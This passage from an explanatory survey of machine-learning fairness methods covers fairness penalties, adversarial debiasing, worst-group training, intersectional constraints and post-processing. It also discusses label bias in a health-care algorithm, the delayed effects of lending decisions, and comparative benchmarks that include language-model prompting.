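Meeting the limit can make a model much less accurate. In the earlier example, the model's only input is whether an applicant has a degree, which 70 people in group A and 30 in group B do. Reweighing left its decisions unchanged, and so does a penalty weight of 0.2 on the disparity. The model keeps selecting everyone with a degree until the weight passes 1.2, and then it rejects all 200 applicants. This makes the two groups' selection rates equal but raises the error rate from 21% to 45%.

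If the employer tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points, the best solution applies the degree rule to a random quarter of applicants and rejects everyone else. On average, it selects 17.5 people from group A and 7.5 from group B. The method generally produces a randomised classifier like this one, which picks one of several models at random for each person. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different decisions, which would be hard to justify to the one who was rejected.

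Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of penalties for disparity and keeps a single model. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one number. With four groups, demographic parity requires three and equalized odds requires six, which they considered too much computation.

In the degree example, parity would cause fewer errors if the model could also use the applicant's group. The lowest possible error rate under parity would then be 32%, reached by selecting everyone in group B with a degree and a random 30 of the 70 people in group A with one. On four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that most methods, including theirs, could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census. But they gave every method the protected attribute as an input, which may have kept the loss small. Their method does not need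 the attribute at decision time, but the tests did not measure how much accuracy a model without it would lose.

The guarantee also holds only approximately for people outside the training data. For most types of model, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a group with 100 records has a margin about ten times as wide as one with 10,000. The method cannot impose equal positive predictive values, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, because that measure is calculated only from the people the model flags, and that group changes with every new model.

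### Adversarial training

Madras and colleagues used an adversary to remove group information from the inputs. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied one to the output. They train a predictor to estimate the label together with an adversary that estimates the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the output contains no information about the group, which satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output improves its estimate only if it reveals more about the group than the label does.

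At each step, the algorithm changes the predictor's parameters *W* in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

*L<sub>P</sub>* is the predictor's loss and *L<sub>A</sub>* is the adversary's. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that improvement that would change the adversary's loss, so that better predictions do not make the group easier to guess. The third increases the adversary's loss, with a strength α that the developer sets.

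Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the US census income data, aiming for equalized odds between women and men:

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men are small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the new model missed 222 more high-earning men and only 2 fewer high-earning women, so the gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It also predicted a high income for a net 195 more women, and 193 of those additional predictions were wrong. If a lender used these predictions, more women would get loans, but the model would be barely better at identifying the women who earn enough to repay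 them.

In an experiment with invented data, where the protected attribute was one of two inputs, an ordinary model gave that attribute a weight of +0.7. The adversarially trained model gave it a weight of about −0.6, which cancelled out the group information in the other input. Like correlation tuning, this amounts to adjusting for group membership and raises the same problem of disparate treatment.

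Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen fairness measure if both models converge and the adversary is as good as possible, under assumptions that they admit neural networks rarely meet. They found the training "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first attempts at equalized odds often came closer to demographic parity, and they had to increase α gradually to fix this. A developer should also measure the disparity directly, in case the adversary is too weak to detect it.

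### Training for the worst-off group

None of the methods so far distinguishes between helping one group and harming another. Sagawa and colleagues use an objective that does. Instead of the average loss, the algorithm minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \text{loss}_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *g* for a group. Making predictions worse for a better-off group does not by itself lower this objective, though that group may still lose some accuracy as a side effect of training.

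On the celebrity photographs, the new objective at first made no difference, and accuracy for the worst group stayed at 41.1%. The network had enough parameters to fit nearly every training photograph, so its errors appeared only on new ones. As can happen with reweighing, the algorithm therefore had almost no training errors to act on.

Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly. When they stopped training early, the new objective raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy by three percentage points. Stopping early while still minimising the average loss lowered worst-group accuracy to 25.0%, so the improvement requires both early stopping and the new objective.

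The groups in this experiment were combinations of sex and hair colour, so the algorithm required both for each training photograph, though not for new ones. The method also depends on accurate labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group's labels are much noisier than the others', the model either fits the noise or never reaches equal losses. In the second case, the noisier group continues to determine the objective long after its predictions have stopped improving.

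### Several protected attributes at once

A model can satisfy demographic parity for each of two attributes and still treat their combinations very differently. Suppose half of each group of applicants are women, and a model selects 90 people as follows:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Group B | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Total | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

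A model can select groups A and B at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate, yet select 80% of the women in group A and only 10% of the men in that group. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". Requiring equal selection rates for every combination of group and sex prevents it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) points out that fairness at the intersections also limits the gaps for each attribute separately, but the reverse does not always hold.

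Fairness across combinations of protected attributes is difficult to enforce because there are so many combinations. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives the example of three genders and three employment statuses, which make nine groups. Comparing eight of them with the ninth takes 16 constraints for demographic parity, because each difference needs an upper and a lower limit. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses a census dataset in which 12 protected attributes define about 56 million subgroups, far more than the 138,554 people in the data.

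Němeček and colleagues add constraints only when necessary instead of writing down millions of them. Their algorithm finds a candidate model, searches for the subgroup that the model treats most unequally, and adds a constraint for that subgroup if the disparity is over the limit. It then repeats the process. They never needed more than 47 constraints, and the loss of accuracy was modest. On new data the disparities exceeded the limit, mostly by less than half of it.

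However, their limit protects the smallest subgroups least. It applies to the difference between a subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population (counting only members who do not have the outcome). With the limit of 0.01 that they used on most datasets, a subgroup with a share of 1% could have any false positive rate. Some allowance for small subgroups is hard to avoid, because nobody can reliably estimate an error rate from a handful of people.

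Lee and colleagues' penalty treats a person's protected attributes as one combined attribute, so it covers the intersections too. It also works less well for groups with few people in the data. With about 5,000 training records from the COMPAS data, some disparities persisted among the very young and the old. *APFEx* (2025) takes a different approach to choosing λ. It treats accuracy and fairness across all combinations of protected attributes as separate goals and produces a range of models, from which the developer must still choose. Each model could improve on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

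### Post-processing as the alternative

Unlike these methods, post-processing, such as setting a separate cut-off score for each group, does not require control over training. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the best cut-offs using only the joint statistics of scores, outcomes and groups, so an organisation that bought its model from a vendor could set them without retraining the model.

One cut-off per group is enough for demographic parity and for what Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match. If the scores are more informative for one group than for the other, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that achieves equalized odds. The solution is to use two cut-offs within a group, accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one and choose by lottery among those in between.

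The earlier model had a true positive rate of 70% in both groups, but its false positive rate was 26% in group A and 7.5% in group B. If the employer has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the most accurate way to equalise the odds is to make the decisions about group B worse. The employer would use the lottery to keep a random 91% of the group B applicants the model selected and add a random 21% of those it rejected. Group B's true positive rate would stay at 70%, but its false positive rate would rise to 26%. The employer would wrongly select about 13 more people from group B, which would raise the total number of errors from about 43 to 56.

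Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. Compared with setting each racial group's cut-off to maximize profit, a single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% as much, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to predict as poorly for every group as for the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. It also made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of all races to get a loan.

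When a lender predicts repayment poorly for a small group, the group's reliable borrowers ordinarily bear the burden because the lender turns them away. Requiring equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better information. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" presents this shift as an advantage, but recommends post-processing only once better features and more data are no longer an option.

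Post-processing can match a training-time intervention if the original score is good enough. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible prediction from the available features and the protected attribute, adjusting it gives the most accurate decisions that satisfy equalized odds, so retraining could not improve on them. This guarantee does not hold for weaker models, and Agarwal and colleagues found that post-processing sometimes made more errors than their training-time method at a similar disparity.

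Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made. A deployer may not have this information, and using it to set cut-offs in hiring would raise the problem of disparate treatment. Penalties, constraints and adversarial training can all produce a model that does not take group membership as an input, but they still use it during training, which may also raise legal questions.

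## Where do these methods assume unfairness comes from, and when are they right?

Reweighing, fairness penalties and adversarial training all treat unfairness as a fault that enters a model through its data or objective and that a developer can remove there. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* and describe this view as dominant, with most researchers seeking a technical remedy for what they see as a technical problem. This sometimes works, depending on how the records were produced, what the label measures and what happens to people after the decision. The training data contain little evidence about any of these.

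### Two views of the same record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker cares about from the measurements that stand in for them. An employer may want to know how well applicants understand the job, but can see only their years of experience. Nobody can observe the real qualities directly, so every argument that a decision is fair has to assume something about them. Friedler and colleagues identify two common assumptions:

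- "What you see is what you get": the measurements match people's real qualities, apart from small errors.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same real qualities, so a large gap in the measurements must be a distortion.

The second assumption also has a moral version, which uses the same mathematics. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but believe that the decision-maker should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school.

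Each assumption supports a different kind of method. If the measurements are accurate, the employer should treat people with similar records similarly, and equalising the groups' selection rates is unfair to better-qualified people who are turned away as a result. Even then, a yes-or-no decision has to treat some nearly identical people differently because they fall on either side of the cut-off. If the groups are equal and the measurements are distorted, the employer should aim for equal selection rates, because treating similar records similarly carries the distortion into its decisions. Reweighing, relabelling and feature repair all aim for equal selection rates, known as demographic parity, so they rely on the second assumption.

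Nobody can tell from the records which assumption is true. If recruiters marked 60 people in group A and 30 in group B "hire", they could have been judging accurately between groups that differed, or they could have been biased between groups that were equal. The same problem arises with arrests. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that the true rate of reoffending usually can't be measured, so nobody can check whether it is the same in both groups.

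Outside evidence can make one assumption more plausible. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability. But a distorted test does not prove that the groups are equal, because it may exaggerate a real difference. If 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would do the job well, following the recruiters' marks passes over 10 good applicants in group B. Selecting 50 from each group instead turns away 10 good applicants from group A and hires 10 people from group B who would struggle.

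### When a constraint undoes the distortion

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes fully offset bad labels without anyone correcting them. They assume that the best possible classifier would select the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in each. They also assume that group A's records are accurate, while in group B some good candidates are missing from the data at random, or recruiters have marked some "reject" at random, or both.

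Suppose that, in a new pool of applicants, 50 out of 100 people in each group pass a skills test. In each group, 40 of those who pass would do the job well, and so would 10 of those who fail. The best available rule is to hire everyone who passes, which is wrong about 20% of the applicants. Recruiters judge group A correctly but overlook a random half of the good applicants in group B, whose records look like this:

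| Group B | Would do well | Would not | Marked "hire" | Marked "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fail the test | 10 | 40 | 5 | 45 |

If the model can use group membership, ordinary training teaches it to reject everyone in group B, because doing so disagrees with only 25 of the recruiters' marks, whereas hiring those who pass disagrees with 35.

An equal-opportunity constraint requires equal true positive rates, measured here by the recruiters' marks. Hiring everyone who passes selects 40 of the 50 people marked "hire" in group A and 20 of the 25 in group B, which is 80% in both. This is the best rule, and it satisfies the constraint even on the bad data because the recruiters overlooked the same proportion of good applicants among those who passed and those who failed. Under the constraint, rejecting everyone in group B would mean rejecting everyone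 in group A too. That would raise the total number of disagreements with the recruiters' marks from 55 to 75, so the algorithm keeps the best rule. Measured by who would really do the job well, the model is 80% accurate with the constraint and 65% accurate without it.

This is the best theoretical case for training-time interventions, and it changes how to interpret the accuracy losses that researchers usually report. A constrained model can match the recorded labels less often and still be more accurate about the outcome that matters.

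The result holds only under certain conditions. For wrong labels alone, Blum and Stangl require

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

where *r* is group B's share of the population, *η* is the error rate of the best rule and *ν* is the share of good candidates in group B whom the recruiters mislabelled. The inequality makes sure that the best rule disagrees with fewer marks than rejecting everyone does. When group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works however many good candidates the recruiters mislabelled or left out, as long as some correct records remain.

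If the condition fails, the constraint can do serious harm. With 400 applicants from group B for every 100 from group A, the constrained algorithm in the example would reject all 500. That would leave group A worse off than without the constraint and help nobody in group B.

The other assumptions matter just as much. If only 20 people in group B passed an equally reliable test, the best rule would find 50% of the good applicants there and 80% in group A, so an equal-opportunity constraint would exclude it even if every label were correct. The recruiters' errors also have to be random. If all 25 good applicants they overlooked had passed the test, the recorded true positive rate in group B would be 60% instead of 80%, and the constraint would again exclude the best rule. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

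The result can also fail with a different fairness measure. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates, and mislabelled good applicants who pass the test count as false positives. The best rule therefore has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, which violates equalized odds. If these applicants were missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalized odds would work as well as equal opportunity, but demographic parity would fail. Removing half the good applicants from group B leaves 75 people in its records, of whom the best rule selects 30, or 40%, compared with 50% in group A. Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate for wrong labels too, although in this example it would lead to the right rule, because mislabelling people does not change how many pass.

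Blum and Stangl also tested a form of reweighing, which gives group B's "hire" records more weight until the two groups' hire rates match. It corrects either distortion alone but can fail when they occur together. If recruiters mislabel good candidates while records of weaker candidates go missing, group B's hire rate can already match the other group's, so reweighing changes nothing.

A developer therefore has to know how the data became biased before choosing a remedy. The equal opportunity constraint may also conflict with US hiring law, because the most accurate classifier that satisfies it can need a separate cut-off for each group, as *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) notes.

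### Predicting the wrong outcome

In Blum and Stangl's model, the label is a damaged version of the right outcome. A developer can also choose a label that measures something else. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the US health-care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex conditions extra attention from nurses and doctors. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

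The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care, as reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

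To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a benchmark based on patients' actual conditions, and no retrained model achieved it.

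The researchers then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

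Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The model became worse at finding patients with high costs but better at finding sick patients, whom the programme was meant to help.

Standard fairness measures could have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so a demographic parity constraint would have reduced their share to about 12%. Neither of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions holds here, because the record was distorted and the groups differed in health. Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, and White patients had 1.2. Checking the scores against the label, cost, would have revealed almost nothing wrong, since patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race.

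A better label is not always available. No database records every crime, for example, so developers use arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that leaving out some inputs can help. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. Yet a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will give that person the higher score, which ranks the two correctly by risk of arrest but wrongly by risk of offending. In general, developers should drop an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the other way round.

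Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another to predict them from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. A developer predicting crime has to guess how each input relates to the unrecorded outcome. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible, and otherwise testing a range of plausible assumptions.

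A small sample may also be enough to spot a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a measure called AEquity to compare cost and illness as labels, with records from only 1,024 patients. But such a comparison is possible only if someone has recorded a better outcome to use as the label.

### Effects after the decision

Even with the right label, a decision that looks fair on the day can harm people later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default. For someone who repays with probability *ρ*, the expected change is

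$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho + c_-\,(1-\rho)$$

where *c*<sub>+</sub> is the gain from repaying and *c*<sub>−</sub> is the (negative) effect of defaulting.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and a default takes away 100. A loan then helps people, on average, if their chance of repaying is above two in three. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it wants a chance of at least 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. If the bank lends to the likeliest repayers first, the group's average score changes as follows:

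| Loans to the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7.0 |
| 40 | +9.5 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −0.5 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank makes 20 loans to the group. Raising the number to 40 helps the group, because the extra borrowers are likely enough to repay that they benefit from a loan, though not likely enough for the bank to profit. But if the other group is much larger and the bank wants to lend to 80% of it, demographic parity leads the bank to lend to 80% of this group as well, which means 80 loans. Of these, 40 go to people who are as likely to default as to repay, and the group ends up worse off than if the bank had lent to none of its members.

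Liu and colleagues show that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, demographic parity lowers the average but equal opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, which this example satisfies, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average. The constraints are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because the extra borrowers are then more likely to repay than the bank predicts. As in Blum and Stangl's model, the case for a constraint is stronger when the records understate a group's abilities.

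If a bank knew how loans affect people, it could choose borrowers on that basis instead of relying on a fairness measure, but few banks are likely to know this well. Liu and colleagues' model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan does not affect a person's score.

Delayed effects can also favour fairer policies. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies after each has changed the population it serves. When a policy improves the position of the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate, giving fairness enough weight eventually benefits the lender too, as long as borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group become better prospects after a loan than after a refusal. If the policy narrows the gap partly by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, the lender's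 gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged one.

What benefits the lender does not always benefit borrowers. If the lender judges its policy by accuracy, that accuracy can rise because applicants have become less creditworthy and are therefore easier to reject correctly.

### Where the system ends

A model's errors only partly determine how an organisation treats people. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues criticised fairness research for treating the model as the whole system. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, quotes their complaint that narrow technical approaches "miss the broader context". Equal error rates would not have stopped the judge in Zilly's case from using COMPAS for a purpose its designer had not intended. Retraining a model also cannot soften how officials treat the people it flags, and that treatment caused much of the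 harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Adding a human decision-maker does not necessarily help. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could use their own knowledge of patients, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

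Methods that treat each person as a separate record can miss unfairness that arises from connections between people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a route planner that improves traffic overall but diverts customers away from local businesses in certain neighbourhoods. This can happen even when the maps and travel times are accurate, because the harm comes from how the planner's objective interacts with the street network.

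Researchers argued publicly about the source of bias in 2020, after a system for sharpening photographs turned non-white faces, including Barack Obama's, into white ones. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Hundreds of people responded, some defending this as a technical explanation and others accusing LeCun of ignoring scholars who had long argued that the problem went beyond datasets. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known of those scholars, took part. According to Zajko, the two sides also meant different things by "bias". The researcher Sara Hooker has since argued that choices in a model's design matter too.

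The evidence supports Hooker. Sagawa and colleagues more than doubled accuracy for the worst-off group without changing the celebrity photographs they trained on. The shortage of blond men in the data created the risk, but the model's design determined how much harm resulted. In the health-care case, perfectly accurate cost records would have led to the same result, because the fault lay in the decision to predict cost. Zajko adds that blaming the data can deflect responsibility from the people who build the system.

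Still, developers can correct many of these faults through better design. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable" without any special training method. After they contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

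Designers can also look for unfairness in the whole process that surrounds the software. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted a method from safety engineering to examine every step of a hiring process, including those that involve no software. They applied it at a machinery company and a public university, and found possible sources of unfairness in up to 27% of the steps and other elements they examined. The remedies included independent review and collective decisions. Staff thought most of them were appropriate but warned that circumstances in their organisations might make them hard to carry out. The study relied on the judgement of staff and experts, so it is weaker evidence than a measured change in who gets hired.

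Such corrections depend on someone finding the fault and persuading the organisation to act. They also leave companies to decide what their models should predict, which is one reason some critics say that technical fixes shift power to companies. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the wrong label because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as data on patients' later health. Outside researchers seldom get that much access, because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. The manufacturer agreed to work with Obermeyer's team on a better version, but the team acknowledges that other developers might respond differently.

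## How well do the methods work in comparative tests?

Researchers who propose a fairness method usually test it themselves, preparing the data in their own way and often using only one or two measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested every method on the same prepared data. The methods included Feldman and colleagues' repair of the inputs and several changes to the training algorithm, and the five datasets covered income, credit, reoffending and firefighters' promotions. The researchers trained each method on a random two-thirds of each dataset and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

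No method performed best on either accuracy or fairness. The same method's fairness score could also vary considerably between random splits of the data.

Sampling error alone can cause large swings in the measured gap between groups. Suppose a model selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B in the long run, and a developer tests it on 33 people from each group. The standard error of the measured gap is about 12 percentage points, so one test could easily show a gap of 18 points and the next a gap of 42. The difference between two fairness methods is often smaller than this variation.

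Results depend even more on how the data is split when groups are small. Ferrara split the COMPAS and US census income data 20 times and looked for gaps in favourable predictions among combinations of protected attributes. For small groups, a fixed limit on the gap found a violation in only about half of the splits, while an interval estimate that widened for smaller groups gave a consistent answer. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers drew 1,000 records from the HELOC credit dataset, trained a model and measured its disparity, repeating the process 10,000 times. The disparity again varied widely with the sample. A result from a single split may therefore be due to chance. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that change the training algorithm, attributes some of the conflicting results in earlier work to inconsistent splits and data preparation.

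### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, dealt with chance by repeating every test 50 times. They compared 17 methods (12 distinct ones, some in several versions) that change the data, the training or the outputs. The eight tasks came from five datasets, and the researchers used seven types of model. This gave 938 combinations of method, model and task. They counted a gap as smaller only if the change was statistically significant:

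| Gap between groups in | Share of combinations in which it shrank |
|---|---|
| Favourable predictions | 59% |
| True positive rates | 52% |
| True and false positive rates, averaged | 50% |
| Overall error rates | 24% |

On average, the methods measurably improved fairness in 46% of the combinations tested. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of combinations. Across all 11 measures of predictive performance, significant declines occurred in an average of 53%.

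Reducing the gap is of little use if accuracy collapses. In the census data, 75% of people have a low income, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 75% accurate and has no gap in favourable predictions. Chen and colleagues used this to set a minimum standard. They replaced a growing random share of an ordinary model's predictions with the most common outcome and recorded how much accuracy and the gap fell. A useful method should lose less accuracy than this for the same reduction in the gap.

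Reweighing did best by this standard. In 77% of cases it either beat the random replacement or improved both fairness and performance. The worst method, a form of post-processing, did so in 13%. Across all methods, fairness and performance both worsened in 25% of cases. One reason is that a method aimed at one measure can worsen another. For example, one post-processing method reverses uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues set it to equalise selection rates, accuracy and the gap in selection rates both worsened in only 1.3% of cases, but accuracy and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates both worsened in 22.6%.

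Reweighing did well in the study by Chen and colleagues, but Saini and colleagues found that its weights did no better than equal weights. The results may differ because the studies compared reweighing with different alternatives. Chen and colleagues used a deliberately crude one. Saini and colleagues trained 1,000 models with equal weights on each data split, changing only the random seed, and kept the best trade-offs among them. This makes ordinary training much more likely to match reweighing.

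When Saini and colleagues measured performance by accuracy, searching for weights helped on far more datasets when the fairness goal was demographic parity than when it concerned false negatives. The difference was smaller when they instead measured how well the model ranks people. The searched-for weights then beat both alternatives on seven datasets for demographic parity and on five for false negatives. In their statistical analysis, changing the fairness measure significantly changed the benefit of searching, but changing the performance measure did not.

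### Unprocessing: comparing models on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) argue that two mistakes distorted comparisons between post-processing and more elaborate methods. Researchers often started from models of different quality, so a method could look fairer or more accurate simply because its underlying model was better. They also compared methods that left different gaps in error rates between groups. Post-processing usually made the error rates exactly equal, which reduces accuracy more than leaving a small gap, and most training-time interventions left one.

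Their solution is to undo each fairness method before comparing. It works as follows:

1. Take every trained model, with or without a fairness method, and give each group the cut-off that makes the decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. Cruz and Hardt call this step "unprocessing".
2. Find the model that is now the most accurate.
3. Adjust that model's cut-offs again, this time to get the highest accuracy with an equalized-odds gap no larger than some limit. Repeat this for a range of limits.
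4. Compare the results with all the original models on new data, at the same size of gap.

Suppose a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with a gap of 5 points, while an ordinary model with cut-offs adjusted to remove the gap is 77% accurate. Neither is clearly better. But if unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 80%, and the ordinary model was 82% accurate before its adjustment, the ordinary model has the more accurate scores. With cut-offs that leave a gap of 5 points, it should be at least as accurate as the fairness-trained model, though this isn't guaranteed and needs testing.

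Cruz and Hardt compared the methods using 11,000 models on six datasets. The main experiments used US census survey data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task, and tried 50 settings of each algorithm. In every case, adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model was at least as accurate as every other method at every size of gap between groups, within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method was among the best of the alternatives but took about ten times as long to train as the model it was built on. Zemel and colleagues' learned representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

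Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped these methods arrive at better scores. A developer could then set the cut-offs to produce whatever gap between groups they wanted.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt's, probably in large part because the procedures differed. Chen and colleagues found that equalized-odds post-processing gave the best trade-off in only 4% of their cases, but the version they tested randomly changes finished yes-or-no decisions until error rates match across groups. Cruz and Hardt worked with the model's scores and allowed a small gap in error rates, which often makes randomization unnecessary.

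The conclusion applies to equalized odds and to data in tables, not to images or text. An employer who is not allowed to use race to set cut-offs still has a reason to choose a training-time intervention, even if it produces a less accurate model.

Better algorithms may have little left to gain on such data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) estimates the best trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds that any model could achieve on standard datasets, and finds that leading methods already come close. Together with Cruz and Hardt's result, this suggests that careful tuning matters more than the choice of method, and that further progress depends on better data.

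### Language models against older methods

Large language models can also make predictions from tables if someone turns each row into a sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight traditional fairness methods with eight that work through the prompt. A typical prompt method gives the model 16 past cases, chosen for instance so that half come from the disadvantaged group and half have the favourable outcome. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini. These are some of their results for sex in the census income data, with gaps in percentage points:

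| | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini without examples | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight fairness methods | 78.5% | 15.4 | 10.3 |

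Adversarial training nearly closed the gap in favourable predictions but more than doubled the other gap, so it would have looked like one of the best methods in a study that reported only favourable predictions. The language model did worst on race in the COMPAS data. When it was given no examples, its gap in favourable predictions was 61 points, compared with 29 for ordinary training.

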